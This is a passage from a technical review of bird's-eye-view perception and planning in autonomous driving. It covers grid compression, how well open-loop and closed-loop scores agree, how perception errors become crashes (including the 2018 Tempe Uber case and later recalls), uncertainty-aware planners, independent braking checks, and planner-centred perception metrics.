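| 10,000 | 1 | 66.86 | 36.36% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 (masked only when driving) | 1 | 71.79 | 41.37% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 | 1 | 72.40 | 41.97% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 4 | 74.98 | 48.18% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 16 | 82.62 | 57.43% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 25 | 66.44 | 40.91% | 1.73 m |

Cutting the input to 375 tokens raised the driving score by almost 16 points, while the path error changed by two centimetres. When Holtz and colleagues repeated the 375-token experiment, the driving score varied by about one point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

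Holtz and colleagues argue that the planner with 10,000 cells learned to use irrelevant ones. Its attention maps show sharp spikes on distant cells, some hidden from the cameras, and almost no attention to oncoming traffic. In one example, the planner attended strongly to a traffic light but still ran the red light. They suspect that it had memorised landmarks from the training routes and linked them to actions. Average path error doesn't reveal this, because relying on memorised landmarks produces the right path on most recorded frames and a disastrous one in a few new situations.

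The second row of the table is good evidence for this account. The planner has the same weights as in the first row, but the sides of the grid are hidden while it drives. Its driving score is five points higher, whereas hiding those cells should have lowered the score if the planner had been using them well.

With 240 tokens, the planner seems to have lost information it needed, and the path error also rose by 0.30 metres. So in this experiment, path error reflected missing information but not attention to the wrong places.

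### A fine grid with a coarse reading

These results do not mean that the grid itself should be coarse, because the planner drove worse when Holtz and colleagues trained an encoder to build a 25 × 25 grid directly. The planner received the same 375 tokens after masking, but the driving score was only 72.18 and the success rate 40.36%. Lane departures and collisions with fixed parts of the road layout rose from 0.055 to 0.409 per route.

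BEVFormer's sampling method explains much of this, because a grid with one-sixteenth as many cells takes far fewer samples from the images and can miss fine details. The 100 × 100 grid collects those details first, and the network then learns which to keep. A fine grid also lets a later planner layer process the cells around the intended path in detail.

Detection and planning benefit differently from a finer grid. A detection query attends mainly to cells near one reference point, so smaller cells help it place the box more precisely. A planning query attends to the entire grid, so smaller cells give it more locations to attend to.

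*Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar effect in a planner that reads image tokens and has no BEV grid. The uncompressed version had a success rate of 61.9%, and every compressed version did better. The best reached 68.3%, but compressing the most recent frames as well lowered that to 64.6%.

### Real recordings and high speeds

The effect was much smaller on NAVSIM's real recordings. The complete BevAD had a PDM score of 86.6, which fell to 85.9 without the mask and to 85.6 without joining cells. Part of the difference may arise because a planner's mistakes cannot build up in NAVSIM. Landmarks may also be easier to memorise in CARLA's towns, because the simulator has a limited number of places to drive.

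Guo, Wu and colleagues saw a larger effect on NAVSIM when they changed where the planner's features come from. Their planner, iPad, starts with 64 candidate paths and samples image features only around the car's corners at each point of each path. Replacing BEVFormer's full grid with this method raised the PDM score from 79.4 to 89.8. This gain probably overstates the benefit of the new method, because the version with BEVFormer's grid was a weak baseline that scored below UniAD's 83.4.

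BevAD's mask suits CARLA's maps, but Holtz and colleagues warn that their compression may not carry over to fast motorway driving, where a planner needs information from much further away. A fixed mask could also hide a vehicle approaching quickly from a side road. The mask leaves the area behind the car visible, which helped a version trained on more data learn to give way to an emergency vehicle coming from behind.

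Compression did not remove every wrong association either. The best BevAD version committed red-light violations in 19% of its failed runs. In one of these runs, the car started on red as soon as the pedestrians had crossed, as though it had been waiting only for them.

### Influence of individual road users

Guo, Chen and colleagues (*CADET*, 2026) measured how much individual road users affect planning in SparseDrive, which has no dense grid. They erased one detected road user's features at a time and reran only the planning part. They separately used the position, speed and class of each road user's bounding box to estimate whether that road user could physically affect the car, for example by entering its path.

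Across 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 detected road users, relevant road users changed SparseDrive's planned path 9.5 times as much on average as irrelevant ones, so the planner responds to its surroundings. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one did, so a false detection well away from the car's path could sometimes change the plan. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres. The sample is small, and the test cannot cover road users that SparseDrive failed to detect.

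### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Researchers noticed the weakness of open-loop scores before BEV planners existed. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and compared their errors on recordings with their driving in the CARLA simulator. Among the better half, the strength of the correlation between squared steering error and success rate was only 0.39 out of 1. Two networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

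The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from side-facing cameras, which resemble the views from a car that has drifted off course. Guan and colleagues attribute this generally to open-loop tests scoring the planner in situations produced by the expert's driving, rather than by the planner's own driving as in closed-loop tests.

When training BevAD, Holtz and colleagues randomly rotated the grid by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it sideways by up to 0.75 metres, so that the planner also learned to recover from a poor position. Without these random changes, the driving score fell from 82.62 to 66.60, while the path error rose by only four centimetres.

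To find out whether the newer NAVSIM score is a better predictor, Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

| Planner | PDM score (rank) | Driving score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.02 (2) |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.15 (1) |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.77 (5) |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.15 (3) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.86 (4) |
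| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.71 (6) |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 59.95 (7) |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.81 (8) |

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a planner's two ranks and n is the number of planners. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 ≈ 0.90. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

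Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score across seven planners, where a good predictor would be close to −1. Recalculating the correlation from the seven pairs they list gives −0.14, which is even weaker. UniAD had the lowest path error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

The high correlation for the PDM score is based on only eight planners, which also differ in their cameras, image networks and training data. Driving scores can vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, enough to reverse the order of some adjacent planners in the table. The result supports using the PDM score to separate weak planners from strong ones, but not to choose between two good ones.

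Among the parts of the PDM score, progress along the route predicted the driving score best (0.83) and collision avoidance predicted it worst (0.45). All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collisions, so that score does little to distinguish them. SafeDrive had the best collision score but dropped from third place to fifth. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because the driving scores they used follow Bench2Drive's protocol, which omits those penalties.

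*DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in a simulator, also shows partial agreement between path error and driving performance. AD-MLP was worst on both. VAD had the lowest path error, but UniAD drove best, with a success rate of 47%.

### One planner with two driving scores

A closed-loop score also depends on the scoring rules. CARLA's protocol counts slow driving in the driving score, while Bench2Drive's reports it separately as efficiency, the car's speed as a percentage of nearby vehicles' speed. In *Hydra-NeXt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored nine planners under both protocols, including seven that appear here.

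| Planner | CARLA protocol | Bench2Drive protocol | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP-traj | 36.78 | 59.90 | 77% |
| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 | 69% |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 70% |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 129% |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 158% |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 | 187% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 198% |

The five planners that drove more slowly than nearby traffic gained between 12 and 23 points under Bench2Drive's protocol, and the four faster ones gained between 3 and 8. VAD scores higher than UniAD under CARLA's protocol but lower under Bench2Drive's, and the order of Hydra-MDP and DriveAdapter also reverses. A planner that brakes for objects that do not exist would lose more points under CARLA's protocol, so how much a false detection lowers the score depends partly on the protocol.

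## How a perception error becomes an unsafe manoeuvre

In a modular system, a perception error passes through several steps before it changes how the car moves, and each step can shrink or enlarge it. Perception puts a pedestrian in the wrong grid cell or misses them. A tracker, which links detections from successive frames into one record per object, estimates a speed from the wrong positions. Prediction uses that speed to estimate where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, the planner chooses a path around those positions, and the controller steers and brakes to follow it. The car then ends up somewhere it would not have been with a correct grid, and its cameras take the next images from there.

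### A detection half a second late

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its lane 30 metres ahead. The system takes 0.5 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

d = v × t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops 3.75 metres short of a pedestrian if it starts braking 22.5 metres away. If the detector reports the pedestrian half a second late, the car travels another 7.5 metres before braking and has only 15 metres left to stop. It hits the pedestrian at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 15), or about 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h).

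| Delay in detection | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 m | Stops 3.75 m short |
| 0.25 s | 18.75 m | Stops level with the pedestrian |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | Hits at 6.7 m/s |
| 1 s | 7.5 m | Hits at 11.6 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 0 m | Hits at 15 m/s |

The first quarter-second of delay uses up the spare distance. After another quarter-second, the vehicle can no longer stop in time and has an impact at 24 km/h. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) name bad weather and hidden objects as conditions that delay detection and classification.

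A lower speed would compensate for the delay. At 13 metres per second, the car would stop in 27.1 metres even if it detected the pedestrian half a second late.

### Wrong speeds, false detections and misplaced kerbs

An error in another vehicle's estimated speed makes the planner mispredict where that vehicle will be. Suppose the planner is evaluating a turn across the path of an oncoming car that is 45 metres away and travelling at 12 metres per second. If perception estimates the speed at 10 metres per second, the planner predicts that the car will be 15 metres away after three seconds, but it will be only 9 metres away. The planner also predicts that the car will arrive in 4.5 seconds, when it will actually arrive in 3.75. A planner that accepts any gap longer than four seconds would wrongly start the turn.

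Heading errors grow in the same way. BEVFormer's average heading error is 0.37 radians. For a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, an error of that size moves the predicted position 3.6 metres sideways after one second. That is about the width of a lane, so the planner may treat a vehicle in the next lane as cutting in.

A false detection can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the planner brakes at 6 m/s² for an object that does not exist, while another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a closing speed of 9 m/s.

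A misplaced road edge matters most when the planner needs the full width of the lane. If it plans to leave 0.3 metres between the wheels and the kerb while passing a cyclist, and the grid shows the kerb half a metre too far out, the wheels will be 0.2 metres over the real kerb. If the grid shows the kerb half a metre too close, the planner may move towards oncoming traffic.

### What shrinks an error and what enlarges it

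Replanning corrects many distance errors because they shrink as the car approaches. With the camera from the earlier distance examples, a tilt of a third of a degree can make a pedestrian 30 metres away appear 34 metres away. A planner that aims to stop 2 metres before the pedestrian would then brake at 4.6 m/s² after the half-second reaction time, and without replanning the car would hit the pedestrian at 4.3 metres per second. But half a second into braking, the pedestrian is 15.6 metres away and the same tilt adds only one metre. If the planner replans at that point, the car brakes at 5.5 m/s² and stops a metre before the pedestrian.

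Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, describe this feedback mathematically. If the perception error never exceeds η, the set X of states the car could be in changes at each step as

Xₖ₊₁ = (A + BK)Xₖ ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW

A describes how the state changes without control, B describes the effect of the controls, and K describes how strongly the controller responds to the state it perceives. EW covers outside disturbances, and ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other. Suppose a controller corrects 30% of the car's perceived sideways offset at each step, and perception is wrong by up to 0.3 metres. Without disturbances, a largest possible offset of b metres becomes 0.7b + 0.09 at the next step, so the largest possible offset settles at 0.3 metres. If A + BK enlarged the offset at each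 step, the largest possible offset would keep growing.

This analysis needs a limit on the perception error, which is hard to calculate for a large network. Wang, Huang and colleagues calculated one for a small network that judges whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The formula also does not apply to a missed pedestrian, because that error is not a small shift in a known position.

Tracking an object over time reduces the effect of random position errors on its estimated speed. If each position is wrong by about 0.3 metres, a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart is typically wrong by about 4 metres per second. With positions one second apart, the error falls to about 0.4 metres per second. If the tracker loses the object and starts a new record, the speed error returns to the larger value.

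A tracker can also filter out brief false detections by requiring several detections in a row, but this delays confirmation of a real object whose detections flicker. If the tracker requires three in a row at ten frames per second, it confirms a pedestrian detected in every frame in 0.3 seconds. A pedestrian detected in a random half of the frames takes 1.4 seconds on average. In the braking example, even the shorter wait would need to fit within the half-second reaction time.

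Overconfidence makes errors worse because a planner leaves less room around an object whose position it treats as certain. Drift can also make errors worse. A planner trained on human driving has seen few images from a car half over a lane line, so one bad path can lead to a view from which it plans a worse one. Holtz and colleagues address this problem by randomly shifting BevAD's grid during training.

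### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The best-documented example of a perception error leading to an unsafe manoeuvre is a fatal crash on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. A test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo SUV, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system combined lidar, radar and camera data into tracked objects, each with a label such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The system was modular, and its planner received a list of these objects and their predicted paths rather than BEV features.

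The system used an object's label to predict its motion. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane and treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
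| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
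| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The system detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but never predicted that she would cross the SUV's lane. It could use a person's movement to predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

The SUV still had room to stop for much of this time. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the SUV needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and about 42 metres to stop. It was roughly 48 metres from the point of impact when the system first labelled the woman a bicycle.

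With 1.2 seconds left, the SUV was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop within its braking limits. The system then delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

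The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because the operator was looking down towards a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of a system that could not classify the pedestrian or predict her path.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent the collision. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made that estimate after learning what had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual cases.

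### Recalls and investigations since 2025

A recall by the robotaxi company Zoox describes a shorter version of the same chain. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, states that a vehicle moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. Zoox updated the software in all 270 affected vehicles.

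In an earlier Zoox recall, the error was in prediction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a robotaxi travelling at over 40 mph towards a car that edges out of a driveway and stops before entering the robotaxi's lane. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue, and plan a path that left too little time to avoid a collision. The recall followed a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025, in which nobody was hurt.

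The regulator is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-only driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In Tesla's responses, investigators found additional crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation remained open in July 2026, when the agency asked Tesla for more data. None of these records describes the networks involved, so we cannot tell from them whether errors in a BEV grid contributed.

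### When only BEV features reach the planner

A planner that reads BEV features directly, as PARA-Drive's does, receives no object list, so a detector's confidence threshold does not decide which objects reach it. A half-hidden pedestrian may leave a weak trace in the features, and the planner may slow a little, brake hard or not respond, depending on its training. The failure in Tempe could not happen in quite the same way, because relabelling an object does not erase BEVFormer's previous grid. However, the features can still lose a stationary pedestrian or carry forward outdated information about a pedestrian.

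Engineers also lose some safeguards if the system does not output individual objects. For example, they cannot write a rule that keeps the car 1.5 metres from every cyclist. They can decode object boxes from the same grid, but those boxes may not match the information the planner used.

*Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (Delcore, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tests how damaged input affects two end-to-end systems, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor lighting, distorted images and failed cameras. Delcore scored the resulting driving by Total Risk, which combines how soon an incident would happen, how close the car would come and how severe the impact would be.

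When cameras failed, UniAD produced no detections, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that did not exist. Missing detections may lead a system to drive into real obstacles, while false ones may make it brake or swerve for no reason. These failures need different safeguards, because an alarm that looks for sudden clutter in the outputs would catch ST-P3's failure but not UniAD's.

Delcore also trained a model to predict, while the car is driving, how far Total Risk has moved from its level under normal conditions. The model uses the outputs of the system's auxiliary tasks, such as detection and mapping. The outputs of the early tasks were the most useful for prediction, presumably because later tasks combine several sources of error. Models trained on severe conditions also worked on milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed badly on severe ones. A warning system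 trained on light rain therefore can't be relied on to recognise a failed camera.

### Passing uncertainty to the planner

A planner can allow for perception errors if the perception system also outputs its uncertainty. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a road map with uncertainty estimates on the BEV grid to a camera-based planner. For each cell and map class, the network predicts an average score μ and a spread σ. It then makes several copies of the scores with random noise of size σ, converts each copy into class probabilities, and averages the results. During training, predicting a larger spread can reduce the penalty on cells that are hard to classify.

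Adding up the probabilities of the drivable classes gives p, the probability that a car can drive on the cell. The planner turns this into a safety score:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

H is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. A cell scores 0.95 when p = 0.99, 0.71 when p = 0.9, and 0.50 when p = 0.6. The planner scores each candidate path by its worst cell, so one uncertain cell can lower the score of the whole path. It discards paths that cross non-drivable cells.

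Ryu and colleagues tested versions of the planner on difficult and safety-critical NAVSIM scenes. The table gives the extended PDM score out of 100.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| BEV encoder and planner only | 59.70 |
| With a road map but no uncertainty | 66.55 |
| With a road map and uncertainty | 69.19 |
| Complete, with a training penalty for leaving the lane centre | 69.74 |
| DiffusionDrive, which also uses lidar | 66.24 |

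Most of the gain comes from the road map, and uncertainty adds 2.6 points. The map with uncertainty raised the score for staying on the road from 73.43 to 84.56 but hardly changed the collision score (95.60 to 95.78), which makes sense because the safety score is about where the car can drive. On the full set of test scenes, the complete planner scored 84.26, against 83.96 for DiffusionDrive. NAVSIM never lets a planner revise its path, so these results do not show whether greater caution would leave the car stuck in traffic.

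A planner needs to know how uncertain the predicted positions of moving road users are. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) built a planner that draws an ellipse around each predicted position, sized to contain the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. The planner keeps the car far enough away to avoid a collision wherever in the ellipse that centre lies. If the predicted error is 0.5 metres in each direction, the ellipse for 95% probability is a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres. If the true error is 2 metres, that circle contains the vehicle's centre only about 17% of the time, so an unsafe path can pass the planner's check.

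Shah and colleagues compared two almost identical prediction networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU. Only HAICU receives the detector's class probabilities, for example 70% pedestrian and 30% cyclist. In an earlier open-loop comparison by some of the same researchers, a measurably better predictor led to only slightly different plans. However, the effects of slightly worse plans cannot build up in an open-loop test.

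The 2026 study ran closed-loop tests on nuPlan, in which other vehicles react to the car. Its scores run from 0 to 1, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06.

| Predictor | Planning 3 s ahead | Planning 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and heading | 0.70 | 0.72 |

HAICU's advantage is large at eight seconds, but it is weak evidence for passing on class uncertainty. nuPlan does not include class probabilities, so HAICU could not use the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to more realistic uncertainty in HAICU's predictions. The constant-speed rule complicates that explanation because it beat Trajectron++ even though, by their measure, its uncertainty was by far the least realistic of the three.

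Uncertainty that is too large can also make a planner worse. When the predicted uncertainties were multiplied by factors from a quarter to five, HAICU scored best (0.77) at a third of the original uncertainty, and its score fell to 0.64 at five times the original. Smaller uncertainties let the car make more progress but brought it closer to collisions.

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in planning among pedestrians. Planners succeeded more often when the predictor's confidence estimates closely matched its actual errors, but modest improvements in that match made no noticeable difference. This may help explain the similar plans in the earlier open-loop study.

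Giving the planner uncertainty about object positions does not help when perception misses an object completely, because there is no estimated position to attach the uncertainty to. A planner can still slow down where its view is blocked. SUPER-AD's map represents some of the uncertainty in such areas, but only about the road surface.

### Independent collision checks

Another safeguard is a separate automatic emergency braking system, which brakes if the car is about to hit something, whatever the planner intends. Volvo had fitted one to the SUV in Tempe, with its own radar and camera, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands.

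Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, which slowed it enough for her to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse at night. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while Uber's software was driving.

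A check helps most when it fails in different situations from the main system. UniAD's path correction is weak in this respect because it takes its obstacles from the same grid as the planner. A second detector that uses the same cameras can also fail at the same time as the first. Suppose two detectors each miss 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 50% in dense fog, and fog accounts for 1% of encounters. Each misses about 0.6% overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle in about 0.004% of encounters. Because fog affects both, they do so in 0.25%, about 70 times as often.

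The Tesla investigation concerns a similar weakness. Tesla added software to detect when its cameras are not working well and warn the driver, but in the crashes that the regulator reviewed, it did not recognise the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's analysis, an updated version might have affected three of the nine crashes. Full Self-Driving uses no radar or lidar, so no other kind of sensor could have detected a vehicle that the cameras missed.

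Information from outside the car can provide a more independent check. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* (Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal) proposes using hazard messages that the car receives by radio, which can describe an obstacle its own sensors cannot detect. Because the messages may be wrong, the car responds to them only by slowing down gently. It brakes harder or takes other emergency action only if its own sensors confirm the hazard. In the braking example, a warning that slowed the car to 13 metres per second before the pedestrian appeared would have prevented the collision, even with the late detection.

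## Measuring which perception errors matter to a planner

Missing a pedestrian in the self-driving vehicle's path can cause a crash within seconds, while missing a car parked down a side street usually has no effect. Average precision, which makes up half of the nuScenes Detection Score, hardly distinguishes between these errors. It doesn't account for the vehicle's path, so every missed object in a class lowers the score by about the same amount. The score is then averaged over classes, so the two errors affect it differently only because pedestrians and cars aren't equally common in the test scenes.

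Planner-centred metrics instead score a perception error by its effect on the plan.

### Comparing plans with and without the errors

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed running the same planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detector's output, and comparing the results. Their planner is a small network that outputs probabilities rather than a single path. It looks up to four seconds ahead in quarter-second steps, and for each step it gives every 0.3-metre cell of a top-down grid the probability that the car will be there. The planning KL divergence adds up the differences over all the steps:

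PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o\*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | o) )

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here x is the car's position, o\* is the set of true objects over the past two seconds and o is the set of detected ones. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so lower is better.

Suppose the grid has only two cells, one before a crossing and one beyond it, and a pedestrian is on the crossing. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping before the crossing and 10% to driving over it. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities become 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the detector instead misses a parked car and the probabilities become 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002.

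Philion and colleagues tested the metric by deleting five vehicles from each nuScenes scene. The divergence was larger when the deleted vehicles were close to the car or moving fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score stayed roughly the same. They also used the metric to rank the scenes for MEGVII, a lidar detector. In the worst-ranked scene, a false detection directly ahead made the lorry in front appear to be reversing, so the planner expected the car to stop. In the best-ranked scene, the detector reported several nonexistent pedestrians, but they didn't affect the plan because the car was waiting at a traffic light.

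They then showed online workers pairs of flawed detections for the same scene, choosing pairs on which the two metrics disagreed. In 79% of 730 responses, the errors that workers called more dangerous were the ones the divergence scored as worse. This is modest evidence, because some workers' comments suggest that they misunderstood the task, and the study measured opinions rather than crashes.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compares the divergence with average precision for three detectors. The two metrics broadly agree but differ in particular conditions, such as at junctions or in dense traffic. MEGVII's mean average precision was 0.49 whether the car was stationary or moving slowly, but its divergence rose from 0.13 to 1.24. This difference makes sense because a stationary car will mostly stay where it is whatever the detector reports.

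According to the same study, the planner is not given the car's route, so at a junction it has no information about whether the car should turn. An error that matters only for a left turn could therefore raise the divergence even when the car is going straight. The planner also forecasts all four seconds without new observations, so the metric cannot reflect corrections from replanning.

### Weighting objects by the planning cost

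In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) object to tying a metric to one planner. If the score is poor, engineers cannot tell whether the detector made serious errors or the planner handled small ones badly. Such a metric may also favour detectors whose output matches the planner's input format.

Ivanovic and Pavone instead use a cost function, which assigns a cost to any path but does not specify how a planner searches for the lowest-cost one. Their function sums weighted penalties for leaving the lane centre, pointing away from the lane direction, being far from the goal, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other road users now or in the next three seconds. They fitted the weights to human driving from nuScenes so that the paths people drove have a lower cost than small variations on them.

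The next step is to calculate how fast the cost changes when an object's position shifts slightly. This sensitivity, g, is large for a pedestrian stepping into the road and close to zero for one on the far pavement. It can then weight any ordinary error measure. In one version,

weighted error = (1/N) × Σ_a (1 + g_a / Σ_b g_b) × error_a

where N is the number of road users and error_a is, for example, the position error for road user a. If there are two road users with sensitivities of 3 and 1, their weights are 1.75 and 1.25. In this version, no road user can count more than twice as much as an irrelevant one, so a serious error can still disappear in an average over many harmless ones.

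For detection, Ivanovic and Pavone divide the distance limit for matching a box to a real object by 1 + g, where g is the object's sensitivity. An object with a sensitivity of 1 must then have a box within 1 metre instead of 2. This rule lowered MEGVII's average precision for cars, and Ivanovic and Pavone conclude that the detector makes errors likely to affect planning. But the rule can only tighten the limit, so nearly any detector would score somewhat lower.

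Sensitivity describes the effect of small shifts and can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose the cost of being d metres from an object is 1/d, so the sensitivity is 1/d². The table shows two errors that change the true cost by the same amount.

| True distance | Detected distance | Estimate from sensitivity | Actual change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 m | 3 × 1/16 = 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 m | 4 m | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.75 |

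The second error is more dangerous because the planner relies on space that does not exist. The sensitivity gives this error more weight here. But the first error could cause emergency braking, and the estimate is only a quarter of the actual change.

### Measuring the change in expected utility

A utility-based metric from 2023 measures the full change in the planner's assessment, not just its slope. Many planners give each candidate action a utility, a number that combines safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. If a\* is the best action in the true scene and a is an alternative, the planner's preference for a\* is

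ξ(a\*, a) = E[U(s, a\*)] − E[U(s, a)]

where s is the state of the scene and E is the average over the states that the planner considers possible. The metric records how much the preference changes when detected objects replace the true ones, and keeps the worst case over all the alternatives:

score = min over a of [ ξ_detected(a\*, a) − ξ_true(a\*, a) ]

The score is zero if no alternative has gained on a\*, and negative otherwise.

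For example, suppose a traffic cone stands at the roadside. Hitting it has a utility of −10, braking hard always has −5, and driving on without hitting it has 0. In the true scene, the planner therefore prefers driving on by 5. If perception reports a 40% chance that the cone is in the car's path, the expected utility of driving on drops to −4. The planner still prefers driving on, but by 1 instead of 5, so the score is −4 even though the plan is the same. At a 60% chance, the planner would brake.

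The planning KL divergence can be small even when a perception error greatly increases the planner's costs. In one test scene, the car was driving straight ahead when two false vehicles appeared, one on each side of it. The planner had nowhere else to go and continued straight, so the divergence was only 0.25, far below the averages of 7.9 to 9.2 for three detectors in the same study. The utility score was −61.7, far worse than the detectors' averages of −9.1 to −11.7, because the planner's cost for being close to other objects had risen sharply.

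Going straight was the right choice, and the false vehicles would have caused no harm if the road ahead stayed clear. But if a child had run out, the planner would have ruled out steering around the child because of them. The utility score reflects this loss of options, while the divergence measures only the change in the planned positions.

The divergence can also understate sudden braking at low speed. In a recorded scene, a false vehicle appeared just in front of a car that was already slowing down. The magnitude of the planned braking jerk rose from 0.7 to 76 m/s³, but the car was moving so slowly that its planned positions hardly changed. The divergence was 0.8 and the utility score was −115.

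In a third test, the detector missed a stationary obstacle in front of a car that was travelling at 14 metres per second and needed about 30 metres to stop. The divergence was highest for the nearest obstacles. The utility score was worst for an obstacle 30 metres away, because the car would have hit a nearer one even if the detector had found it. The utility score therefore identifies the errors that decide whether a crash happens, but it gives too little weight to the crash's severity, since braking for an obstacle 20 metres away would still reduce the impact speed.

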